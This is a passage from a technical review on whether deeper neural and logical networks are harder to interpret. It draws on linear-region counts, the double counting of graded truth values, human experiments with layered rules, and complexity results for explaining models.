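### Linear regions in ordinary networks

Researchers have done far more counting in *ReLU networks*, the common kind in which a unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The inputs are numbers, so they form a continuous space. A first-layer unit is on for every input on one side of a flat boundary. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) explain in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that a later unit's boundary can bend wherever it meets an earlier unit's boundary. So a later unit may be on for an oddly shaped set of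 inputs, or for several separate sets.

These boundaries cut the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the same units are on, and the whole network reduces to one linear function. (In work on ReLU networks, "activation pattern" instead means the list of units that are on for an input.) A *linear region* is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network is linear. It corresponds roughly to a block in a logical network.

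*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that the number of linear regions a network can have grows exponentially with depth. The paper explains this by folding. A layer can replace two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ by their absolute values, which folds the plane like a sheet of paper so that its four quadrants lie on top of each other. The next layer cannot distinguish the quadrants, so any pattern it computes in one repeats in the other three, and it can fold the result again. After three such layers, a unit that responds to one small patch of the folded sheet could respond to up to 64 separate patches of the original plane.

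Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the number of linear pieces along a straight line through the input space is at most the product of (units + 1) over all layers. This limit is 97 for 96 units in a single layer, and $33^3 = 35{,}937$ for the same number of units in three layers of 32.

Hanin and Rolnick trained a network of this second shape to recognise handwritten digits and counted about 96 regions along a line, roughly one per unit, as they had predicted. They proved that, under mild conditions, the average number of regions in a given volume of a randomly initialised network's input space is at most of the order of the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. With two inputs, their estimate for 96 units is $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions, and randomly initialised networks started with about that many.

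Training changed the number of regions by only a small factor, even when the researchers encouraged complexity by giving some of the digits random labels and by having the network memorise random labels for points in a plane. The number rose with the amount of memorising. They argue that many regions require a unit to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line. The sum inside the unit must then cross its threshold repeatedly, which requires very large or very well-coordinated weights. Random initialisation is unlikely to produce such weights, and gradient descent seems to have trouble finding them.

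A companion paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), notes that one can construct deep networks with exponentially many regions or with only one. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) built the first kind by restricting the weights so that a network of depth $d$ has exactly $2^d$ regions and keeps them during training. On convex functions of one variable, their networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised ones. Deep networks can therefore make use of exponentially many regions, but ordinary training rarely produces that many.

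Later measurements mostly agree. Qi and colleagues counted every region inside a square of the input plane for a network with three layers of 32 units. The network had about 1,150 regions before training, about 4,200 after training on 500 points with random labels, and 41 after training on 10,000 such points. In the last case, the network had failed to find any useful boundary between the classes, so the low count doesn't mean its solution was readable. In another experiment, they looked for the smallest network of three equal layers that could fit a one-dimensional curve with 16 straight pieces. Five units might be enough in theory, but in practice it took 144.

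Regions can also thin out near the data. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) repeated an earlier experiment by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the training data fell sharply late in training. They also proved that networks that learn low-dimensional representations have a lower density of regions around the data.

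These results are only partly encouraging for depth. They compare deep networks with shallow ones that have the same number of units, and both can be very complicated. The digit images have 784 inputs, and when there are more inputs than units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound for 96 units is $2^{96}$, which excludes nothing. They counted regions along lines and in flat cross-sections because counting all of them becomes impractical. No one has shown that the same holds for trained AND/OR networks, whose units are much less smooth and are trained differently. The parallel makes it plausible that trained logical networks have simpler patterns than their depth allows, but how much simpler remains to be measured.

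### Graded truth values

So far, we have treated every unit as either on or off. But logical networks use graded truth values during training, which means a unit's value can drift away from the value it should have for its concept as layers are added.

In the networks of Perreault and colleagues, an AND unit multiplies its bias, $\alpha$, by one factor for each input, as described earlier. An OR unit swaps the two kinds of factor, so an input with truth value $c$ contributes $1 - mc$ if its weight is $m$, and $1 - m(1 - c)$ if its weight is $-m$. The unit's value is 1 minus the product of $1 - \beta$ and all these factors, where $\beta$ is its bias.

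With all weights at 1, $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0, the AND is the product of its inputs, and the OR is 1 minus the product of their complements. For an AND unit, $\alpha$ is the probability that all unrecorded requirements are met, given that the recorded ones are. For an OR unit, $\beta$ is the probability that an unrecorded condition switches the unit on when no recorded one does. If a data set records shape but not colour, and half of all balls are green, a unit for "green ball" should have a bias $\alpha$ of 0.5, which gives every ball a value of 0.5.

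The formula goes wrong when two units depend on the same unknown fact. Perreault and colleagues give the example of "heavy green ball" and "bouncy green ball". Suppose we know that a ball is heavy and bouncy but don't know its colour. If the probability that it is green is 0.5, both units should have the value 0.5. Both hold if the ball is green and neither does if it isn't, so their AND and their OR should also be 0.5. But the formula multiplies the two values for the AND, which gives 0.25, and it gives 0.75 for the OR. In both cases it counts the uncertainty about "green" twice.

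The error can become large when it is repeated over several layers. Suppose each layer contains two copies of the same concept and the next layer combines them with AND. The concept never changes, so a value of 0.9 should stay at 0.9. Instead it falls to 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.43. If we call a unit on when its value is above 0.5, the same input leaves the concept on for the next two layers but turns it off in the third.

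The OR layers push values up, but in general they don't undo the effect of the AND layers. If we combine the concept with itself by AND and then by OR, 0.9 goes to 0.81 and then to 0.96, and the next pair of layers takes it to 0.99. Starting from 0.6, the same steps give 0.36 and then 0.59, and further pairs of layers drive the value slowly towards 0. Values that start above about 0.618 move towards 1, and values that start below it move towards 0. A deep enough network of this kind would therefore make a moderately likely concept nearly certain and a slightly less likely one nearly impossible, without any new evidence.

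### When the independence assumption holds

The product formulas are correct if the concepts in a layer are independent of each other once we know the input. This is one of three independence assumptions that Perreault and colleagues make, and they call it the least realistic. (The other two concern the weights. One, for instance, has the network treat all combinations of requirements as equally likely, even "green" together with "red".)

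The features satisfy the assumption trivially, because the input determines them. In later layers, it holds only if no two concepts share an input from the previous layer. The growth law is exact under nearly the same condition, that the units below any given unit form a tree. Perreault and colleagues consider the assumption very unlikely to hold in any non-trivial network, and less likely as layers are added. Reusing units keeps a deep network compact, but it also makes the network's graded values wrong.

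Calculating the correct probabilities would require tracking which concepts depend on which missing facts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly even for a single pass through the network. Perreault and colleagues concede that the problem would be catastrophic for a purely probabilistic model. They keep the independence assumption because it isn't needed in the case they care most about, where the formulas reduce to ordinary logic, with yes-or-no features, rounded weights and no missing facts. In that case, combining 1 with itself gives 1 and combining 0 with itself gives 0, through any number of layers.

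Rounding the weights after training removes most graded values, but not all of them. The finished networks may still have biases between 0 and 1, and a numerical feature close to a learned threshold also gets an intermediate value. These networks have only two main layers, so the resulting errors have little opportunity to build up.

Deep logic gate networks are a better test of what happens when graded values pass through many layers, because their gates are mixtures of graded functions until training ends. The *discretization gap* is the difference in accuracy between the graded network and the rounded one. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found on CIFAR-10 that the gap was larger in deeper networks and took longer to shrink during training. They reported a possible accuracy loss of about 3%.

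Double counting is probably not the direct cause of that loss. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) describes Kim's proposal to divide the gap into two parts. The first comes from replacing each mixture with its most probable function, and the second from then evaluating the chosen functions as ordinary logic. When the features are yes or no, the second part is zero for the reason just given, so the whole gap comes from choosing one function per gate. Double counting might still contribute indirectly, since the gates learn from graded values that it has distorted.

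The gap is also largely avoidable. Yousefi and colleagues added random noise to the choice of function and made every gate use a single function on each forward pass, so the network behaved the same way during training as it would afterwards. This reduced the gap by 98% and kept it small at every depth they tried. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* reports that, once gates with a constant output were removed, the gap grew only slightly with depth in networks of up to ten layers. Multiplying many graded values also weakens the training signal, and *sLTN* (2026) notes that this effect can compound in nested ANDs.

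Graded values are a reason to round a deep logical network before interpreting it. An intermediate value several layers up may reflect real uncertainty about the object, or only how many times the network has counted the same uncertainty. Rounding determines which inputs switch each unit on, but those inputs can still form as many separate groups as the unit's definition allows.

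## Do people find concepts built on other concepts harder to use?

Only experiments can show how much trouble people have with long definitions or scattered activation patterns. Psychologists and computer scientists have run a few relevant ones. In most, people used short sets of rules with one layer of intermediate concepts between the facts and the answer, and the researchers measured their speed and accuracy.

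### Meals and medicines for aliens

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, asked people to check meal recommendations for aliens. Each participant saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules for what it likes to eat and a suggested meal, then said whether the meal agreed with the rules. Another version used symptoms and drugs. The researchers chose aliens because nobody has prior beliefs about their tastes or illnesses, and wrote the rules by hand to imitate the output of a machine learning system.

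Some rule sets introduced a new concept. In one, the first line defined an alien as "windy" if it was checking the news or coughing, and later lines referred to "windy". The alternative version wrote out "checking the news or coughing" wherever "windy" would have appeared. In the terms used for logical networks, the first version keeps a hidden unit on its own line and the second unfolds it. In a footnote, Narayanan and colleagues similarly compare defining a concept to naming a node in a neural network.

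They correctly predicted that each new concept would slow people down. They also predicted that a separate definition would still save time compared with long clauses, but this was wrong, as people seemed to do better with one complicated line than with several simple ones.

Much the same team then ran a larger version with three tasks instead of one, reported in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants checked a recommendation, chose an acceptable one, or decided whether changing one fact would change the alien's satisfaction with it. Separate experiments varied the length of the rules, how often the same facts recurred in them, and the number of new concepts. The experiments on concepts used one, three or five, either defined separately or written out inside the rules. Participants needed every concept to reach the answer,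 so they couldn't skim for the relevant one.

The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They kept only those who answered every question correctly in one of two practice sets, which left 62 people in the concept experiment about meals and 55 in the one about medicines. These people could already follow such rules, so the results may understate the difficulty for everyone else.

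| Change to the rules | Change in response time, in each of the two domains |
|---|---|
| One more new concept | +6.0 s and +5.9 s |
| Concepts written out instead of defined separately | −13.0 s and −7.9 s |
| One more line | +1.2 s and +1.0 s |
| One more term in each rule's output | +2.4 s and +1.6 s |
| One more repetition of each fact | +1.9 s and +0.9 s (not significant) |

A new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. People also rated the rules as harder to use when there were more concepts. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, which Lage and colleagues attribute to having told participants to put accuracy before speed. They expect that under a time limit, people would make more errors instead of taking longer.

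The six seconds are the extra time the analysis estimated for each concept, across both ways of presenting it. Either way, people had to work out whether "checking the news or coughing" applied. Separate definitions added further time beyond the six seconds.

### Why the unfolded version was faster

This result surprised the researchers because breaking complex reasoning into smaller pieces usually seems to help. They cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that one item can combine several others. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. A concept such as "windy" should work the same way, by letting the reader remember one item instead of two.

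Lage and colleagues suggest that readers may have been faster when a concept was written out simply because they could use one long line instead of two, one defining the concept and one using it. Separate definitions may also have made it harder to scan the rules for the facts at hand. If so, highlighting those facts might remove the disadvantage. The researchers also wonder whether the concept's familiarity matters.

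It probably does. "CIA" saves effort because the reader already knows it, whereas "windy" had an arbitrary meaning that clashed with its ordinary one. The names also had little time to become useful, because each appeared only twice in the rules and every question concerned a different alien. Someone who studies one network for a week sees the same units repeatedly, so learning a definition is more likely to be worth the effort.

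Participants may also have been faster partly because they rushed. Accuracy was slightly lower in both domains when the concepts were written out, although neither difference was significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.22).

The most important limitation for the question of depth is that the concepts had only one level. Each concept was an OR of ANDs of facts about the alien, and none depended on another, so going from one concept to five did not make the rule set deeper.

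With more levels, the advantage of writing everything out must eventually disappear. The layer-5 unit whose DNF would take six days to read has a tree of only 121 units, including itself. At six seconds per unit, a person could check an input against all 121 definitions in about 12 minutes. But this assumes that a concept takes six seconds to check however many levels lie beneath it. Testing that would require giving people the same number of concepts both side by side and in a chain, which neither team did. Lage and colleagues ask whether the trade-off would change for problems with many more inputs.

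### Parents and grandparents

*Predicate invention*, in which a program that learns logical rules from examples introduces concepts nobody gave it, offers a more natural test of intermediate concepts. One hope is that it makes the rules easier to read by making them shorter. *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Zeller and colleagues) tested this on 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are made up of logical rules. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the same experiment and a second one.

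The students read four short programs that defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but each program called its relation *p*. For each program, they answered seven questions about who had that relation to whom in a given tree. Each student saw two of the programs with an invented concept, *p1*, which meant "father or mother", and two without it.

The invented concept *p1* shortens the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. Without it, the program needs a separate rule for each combination of fathers and mothers over the three steps from great-grandparent to child, which gives $2^3 = 8$ rules, in line with the growth law. With it, two rules define *p1* and a third applies it three times.

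Even so, the invented concept didn't help in general. The best evidence for it came from "great-grandparent", where it raised scores by about 1.6 points out of seven (p = 0.09), but only among students who had no meaningful names and who answered the questions before trying to name *p*. With four programs and several combinations of conditions, one result of this size could easily be due to chance. The best scores on "ancestor" came from students who had neither meaningful names nor the invented concept, which astonished the researchers.

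"Parent" is also about as favourable a choice as possible, because it is a familiar idea with a ready word for it, even if the program calls it *p1*. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the students already knew all the relations, and they hoped to test unfamiliar ones later. A hidden unit for "green ball or blue stick" would be closer to the unfamiliar case.

### The effect of names

After or before the seven questions, the students also had to suggest a meaningful name for *p*. Those who found the right one scored much higher on every program:

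| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their mean score out of 7 | Students who named it wrongly | Their mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

The remaining students gave no name. On "ancestor", the wrong names were typically too general, such as "related". Students who gave a wrong name scored hardly better than the seven who gave none, who scored 2.86.

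A student who recognises "grandparent" can answer from what they know about families, without working through the rules. Some students seem to have done this on purpose. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes on their papers, and some notes showed that the students had named the relations before answering, without being told to.

But people who are good at following the rules may also be better at working out what the rules mean, and Muggleton and colleagues concede that the link could run in this direction. They asked some students to think of a name before the questions and others afterwards, and naming first did not improve scores in general. Having the right name could still help, since the students had to think of names themselves rather than being given them.

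The better evidence on whether supplied names help comes from varying the words inside the rules. Some students saw "father" and "mother", while others saw *q1* and *q2*, with two-letter codes in place of people's names. Average scores were higher with the meaningful words on all four programs, but the difference was significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03), though it came close for "great-grandparent" (p = 0.07). So meaningful names probably help, but less than the table suggests. A program that names hidden units automatically is unlikely to raise a reader's score on "ancestor" from 3.08 to 5.75.

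Expertise matters too. In the pilot at Imperial College, 13 of the 16 students answered every question correctly, and neither the names nor the invented concept affected the group.

The "ancestor" program comes closest in this experiment to a definition with several levels. An ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor, so the reader may have to apply the same definition several times to answer one question. Students scored lowest on this program. However, beginners are known to find this kind of self-reference difficult, and the students always saw "ancestor" last, when they may have been tired.

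The second experiment by Muggleton and colleagues shows that people can use learned rules even when the words in them mean nothing. They disguised "grandparent" as a relation in a fictitious chemistry and asked 22 students to work out the rules from examples. Only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of seven on a test, then 5.24 on a second test after seeing the rules that a learning program had found. These were the four flat rules, without an invented concept, so the experiment supports using short lists of rules but doesn't show how well people would have done with layered ones.

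### When an explanation does harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, taught people a strategy that a program had learned for noughts and crosses. The strategy relies on the concept of a *pair*, which is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. Its definitions build on each other:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
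- To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has blocked it, you can win in two.

In the learned program, the third definition depends on the second through a chain of four auxiliary concepts. This makes it the closest equivalent in these experiments to a unit several layers up in a network.

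Most adults already play noughts and crosses well, so the researchers disguised it as a game about capturing islands and resources. They tested 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. Half of them trained with feedback alone, and the other half also received explanations in words and pictures.

The explanations helped with positions that could be won in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no difference with those that could be won in one. For positions that took three moves, the scores of people who received explanations fell (p = 0.005).

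Ai and colleagues explain this with a *cognitive window*. An explanation does harm if it contains more than people can absorb, because they then learn only part of it. It doesn't help if applying it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it, as it does for winning in one move. The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their own strategies that the online group could take in about two rules and a group of students about four. The three-move strategy has seven rules when unfolded. The estimates come from the same experiment that the researchers use to support the theory, so they need testing on new data.

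The three-move strategy is deeper and longer than the others and requires the player to look further ahead. Any of these differences could have caused the harm, so the result is not direct evidence against depth. Participants also never saw the chain of auxiliary concepts, because the researchers had removed redundant parts and put the rest into words. The effects were not robust across groups either. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent benefit or harm, and the analysis of students in the island game included only nine people, two of whom had no explanations.

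### Learning the lower concept first

One remedy the researchers proposed was to teach complex strategies in smaller pieces, starting with simple sub-goals. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with sorting in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. A list can be sorted by sorting short pieces of it and then merging them, so sorting can be built from the lower-level concept of merging. Given a definition of merging, their learning program needed three rules for sorting instead of five.

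Participants arranged pieces of fruit by weight, using a balance that compared two at a time. Some learned to merge two ordered rows before they learned to sort, and others learned to sort first. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Those who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). Explanations of merging had no significant effect on scores.

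This fits the idea that a concept is hard to use while it is new and easy once a person knows it. If so, someone reading a deep network would do best to start at the bottom and learn each layer before moving up. But there are two reasons for caution. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned to sort first had the merging lessons in between and more time to forget. The participants also rarely used merging to sort, so whatever they gained from the lessons was mostly not the intended building block. Among those who learned merging first, the sequence of comparisons matched merge sort in 10% of tests without explanations and 2.5% with them.

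### Newer experiments

*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) used explanations with an intermediate concept. For example, a flower has a scent because it needs water, has spiky leaves and has a head larger than its leaves. It needs water because it lives in water. Participants studied two explained examples each of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, then classified six new ones of each kind without help.

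The researchers simplified some of the explanations in two ways. *Clustering* replaced a specific detail with a broader category that had the same effect, so that "lives in water" became "lives in water or mud". *Removal* left out details that did not distinguish the examples, such as spiky leaves when every flower has them. Among the 99 participants, clustering improved accuracy without slowing people down, and clustering and removal together made them both faster and more accurate than the full explanations did. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and group sizes ranged widely, from 15 to 44 people.

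The clusters had no names. Saribatur and colleagues mention earlier research in which a list such as "water, mud" did not necessarily bring the concept "wet" to mind, yet people in this experiment used the lists successfully. As in the experiments with aliens, a short, written-out OR worked well for readers. But clustering also adds information, because someone who reads only that a flower lives in water cannot tell that it could also live in mud. "Needs water" appeared in every version, so the experiment did not test whether people would do better without the intermediate concept.

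Two other recent studies started from trained neural networks. *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes part in group conversations. One version of its network decides in stages, for instance whether to address one person or everyone, then whether to start a topic or respond, and then what kind of remark to make. Another version chooses the whole combination at once. The researchers fitted simple decision trees to both versions' predictions and used the trees to explain the robot's behaviour to 20 people online. They preferred the staged explanations and rated them more helpful for understanding the robot. However, the designers chose the stages themselves and gave them familiar names, which is a considerable advantage over hidden units that a network learns on its own.

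*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of concepts taken from a layer of a vision network. Participants saw five image crops from the same class, one of which belonged to a different concept, and had to find the intruder. They could do this both for the concepts and for the sub-concepts that a recursive method had divided them into. The sub-concepts were slightly easier, though the difference was significant only for people without expertise in machine learning. Participants only had to see what the other four crops had in common, so they did not need to know how the network builds a concept from its parts.

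## Is it provably harder to answer questions about a deeper network?

The experiments with people used rules that were a few levels deep at most. For deeper networks, researchers can instead study how much computation it takes to answer questions about them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question takes strictly less computation to answer for the first class.

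Their questions concern a single decision by a model whose features and output are all yes or no:

- What is the smallest number of features we would have to change to flip the decision?
- What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take?
- If we fix some features and leave the rest free, how many of the possible completions does the model accept?

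They also consider an easier version of the second question, which asks whether a given set of features guarantees the decision.

The unit $w$ from the small network is on if $a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$ are on, or if $c$ and $e$ are on and $a$ and $d$ are off. When all six features are on, $w$ is on, and turning off $a$ alone flips it. The smallest set of features that guarantees this decision is $a$, $b$, $d$ and $f$. If we fix only $a$ as on, $w$ is on for four of the 32 possible settings of the other five features.

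Barceló and colleagues compared three classes of models. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that checks one feature at a time and never checks a feature twice on the same path. Decision trees are a special case. A *perceptron* is a single weighted sum with a threshold. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary ReLU network with hidden layers.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
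|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest guaranteeing set | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does a given set guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions accepted | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. For a coNP-complete question, it can quickly check a counterexample. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete questions are believed to be harder, because even checking a proposed solution is coNP-complete. #P-complete questions are the counting equivalent of NP-complete ones. Most researchers believe that none of these four kinds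 of question can be answered in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

The smallest change that alters the decision is easy to find for a perceptron because each weight measures how strongly its feature supports that decision. We can flip the features that support it most, one by one, until the decision changes. This method no longer works with hidden layers because the effect of one feature can then depend on the others.

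Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is hard for multilayer perceptrons by using vertex cover, an NP-complete problem about graphs. If the graph is a museum, the problem is to place guards in as few rooms as possible so that every corridor has a guard at one end or both. The corresponding network has one feature per room, one OR unit per corridor and an AND unit on top. If we start with no guards, the smallest change that switches the network on places guards in the smallest set of rooms that works. A ReLU network can reproduce these units in a few layers.

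This logical network has only two layers, yet the question is NP-complete. The other hardness results for multilayer perceptrons also hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Ordinary complexity classes therefore don't distinguish a network with a few layers from one with a hundred.

### Six layers against 36

To separate them, Barceló and colleagues used *parameterized complexity*, which measures how the work depends on both the size of the input and a second number. In the museum problem, the second number is the number of guards, $k$. A known method takes time proportional to $2^k$ times the size of the museum, so ten guards multiply the work by about 1,000 however large the museum is. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if it has a method like this, where $k$ doesn't affect the exponent on the size. Finding $k$ people in a crowd who all know each other probably isn't fixed-parameter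 tractable. We can try every group of $k$ people, but the number of groups grows roughly as the size of the crowd to the power $k$.

Researchers sort problems of the second kind into the levels of the *W hierarchy*. Level $t$ corresponds roughly to logical circuits of depth $t$. Barceló and colleagues used a variant called W(Maj). Its circuits consist of majority gates, which are on when more than half of their inputs are on.

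They took the size of the change as $k$ and proved two bounds on the difficulty of the smallest-change question for networks with $3t+3$ layers, counting the output layer. The question is at least as hard as every problem in level $t$ of W(Maj), and it belongs to level $3t+7$. The question for six-layer networks ($t=1$) is therefore in level 10, while the question for 36-layer networks ($t=11$) is at least as hard as everything in level 11. If each level contains problems that are strictly harder than those in the level below, the question is strictly harder for 36-layer networks than for six-layer ones. Under the same assumption, it is strictly harder for networks with $9t+27$ layers than for networks with $3t+3$.

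The theorem requires that the levels of W(Maj) differ, which nobody has proved, and that the number of digits in each weight grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of units.

The two depths are also far apart. The proof doesn't show that the question is harder for 33 layers than for six, because the question could be in level 10 for both. The question is still hard at six layers, where it is at least as hard as everything in level 1. Perreault and colleagues chose two main layers for their logical networks, but the theorem starts at six, so it gives no reason to prefer two layers to three.

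### From classes of networks to a particular network

The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that questions about some 36-layer networks are hard to answer, but questions about a 36-layer network whose gates mostly copy their inputs may be very easy. Barceló and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis should look for the properties that make a model hard to interpret in practice.

Depth also matters less when the change involves few features. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that a computer can try every change of up to $k$ features in any model that it can run quickly. With 100 features and up to three changes, this takes 166,750 runs. With up to ten changes, it takes about 19 trillion. A deeper network makes each run longer but doesn't increase the number of runs.

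Different questions can also give opposite impressions of the same function. Changing any one feature flips the output of parity. But the smallest set of features whose values guarantee its output contains all of them (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025, *Interpretable DNFs*).

The questions are about a model's decisions, whereas Perreault and colleagues were worried about hidden units. We can also ask them about a hidden unit by treating it as the output of the network below it. A more serious limitation is that none of the questions covers what a unit means to a person. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs, such as the belief that shallow networks are easier to interpret. They do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability.

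### Rule lists are hard too

By this measure, even a two-layer list of rules can be hard to interpret. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine questions, including how many inputs belong to a class and whether a feature is irrelevant to it. All nine are tractable for decision trees, but unless P equals NP, none is tractable for DNF formulas (two-layer lists of rules) or multilayer perceptrons.

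Any satisfied rule guarantees that a DNF is on, but the rule may contain conditions that aren't needed. Suppose the rules are "green and a ball" and "not green and a ball". A green ball satisfies the first, but being a ball is enough, because the two rules together cover every ball.

To know whether some features guarantee a positive output, we therefore have to know whether the rules together cover every completion. If we fix no features, the question is whether the DNF is always on. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of a DNF is an AND of ORs, so the DNF is always on exactly when no input satisfies that AND of ORs. Deciding whether an AND of ORs can be satisfied is NP-complete, as *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) notes. Since a completion that switches the DNF off is a counterexample we can check quickly, the question about guaranteeing features is coNP-complete.

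Negative decisions are also harder to explain than positive ones. To guarantee that a DNF is off, we need to make every rule fail. If 20 rules have no features in common, this takes at least 20 features, even if each rule has only two literals. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a family of models interpretable only if there is a fixed $k$ such that at most $k$ features are enough to guarantee any decision, positive or negative. They prove that a yes-or-no function with this property has a DNF of at most $k^k$ rules, each with at most $k$ literals. For $k=3$, that is at most 27 rules, however many features there are. They treat whether a short explanation exists separately from whether a computer can find it efficiently.

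Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding a guaranteeing set from which we can't remove any feature is coNP-hard even for a single rule set with short rules, but fixed-parameter tractable when the number of rules is the parameter. By this standard, a network with a handful of rules is much easier to explain than one with hundreds, even if both are shallow.

Short rules help with the smallest-change question. To switch a DNF on, we can compare the input with each rule and choose the one that needs the fewest changes. To switch it off with at most $k$ changes, we can take any satisfied rule, try breaking each of its literals in turn, and repeat if another rule is still satisfied. If each rule has at most $r$ literals, there are at most $r^k$ sequences of changes to try. For rules of three literals and five changes, that is 243 sequences, while there are about 79 million ways to change up to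 five features out of 100. If the rules can be long, Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the question is W[2]-hard, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

An extra layer can also make some easy questions about a DNF hard. To find an input that switches a DNF on, we only have to satisfy one rule that doesn't contradict itself. Counting all such inputs is #P-complete, but a random sampling method gives a good estimate efficiently. If we allow an AND unit above the ORs, the network can represent any AND of ORs. Finding an input that switches it on is then NP-complete, and even estimating the number of such inputs is hard. The extra layer makes these problems harder for the same reason that definitions grow so quickly when we place AND units above OR units.

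### Questions about the whole model

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) extended the comparison from single decisions to whole models. Its global version of a guaranteeing set is a set of features that determines the output whatever values those features take. For the unit $x$, whose long definition reduced to $a$ AND $b$, the smallest such set is $a$ and $b$.

For multilayer perceptrons, finding the smallest global set is coNP-complete, which makes it easier than finding the smallest set for a single decision. It is easier because a function has just one minimal global set, so a computer can test the features one at a time and drop any that don't matter. A single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, and the order of testing may affect which one the computer finds.

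The pattern is reversed for perceptrons, where the question is easy to answer for single decisions but coNP-complete for the whole model. Hidden layers therefore make the question harder for single decisions but not for the whole model. This is only weak evidence that deep networks are easy to understand globally, because the answer includes which features matter but not how they matter. For $w$, the answer is "all six", which gives a reader very little information.

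### Realistic inputs

All of these questions cover every combination of features, including ones that never occur. This can make explanations longer than necessary. The tic-tac-toe rule about diagonals without Os, for example, works only for finished boards.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) studied explanations that use a second model to exclude unrealistic inputs. Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. For the tree alone, a computer can find a minimal guaranteeing set in polynomial time. However, recognising which images are realistic may require a deep neural network, and finding a guaranteeing set that takes this network into account is NP-hard. More generally, they prove that explaining a classifier in this way is at least as hard as explaining the second model. Explanations of a shallow classifier can therefore be hard to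 compute if they depend on a deep model of what is realistic.

### Circuits and width

Other researchers look for *circuits*, small parts of a network that account for some of its behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham apply complexity theory to this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). One difficulty already arises with rule lists. Suppose we add the rule "heavy" to a list that doesn't mention weight. The original list behaves exactly like the extended one only if it already covers every object, and checking that is coNP-complete. So proving that a part of a network behaves like the whole can be hard even when the network has two layers and someone has already found the part.

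Width may matter more than depth for some questions. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) studied SHAP values for binarized networks, whose weights and unit values are all −1 or 1. SHAP values divide a prediction among the features according to how much each one changes the output on average when added to different sets of other features. Computing them for binarized networks is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time at any depth if the width is fixed.

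Marzouk and colleagues' method takes time that grows exponentially with width but only polynomially with depth. Intuitively, this is because a layer of ten yes-or-no units can have at most 1,024 combinations of values, however many layers come before it. The result covers one type of explanation and one type of network, and it helps little with logic gate networks because their layers are very wide.

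## How do two-layer rule networks keep their hidden units readable?

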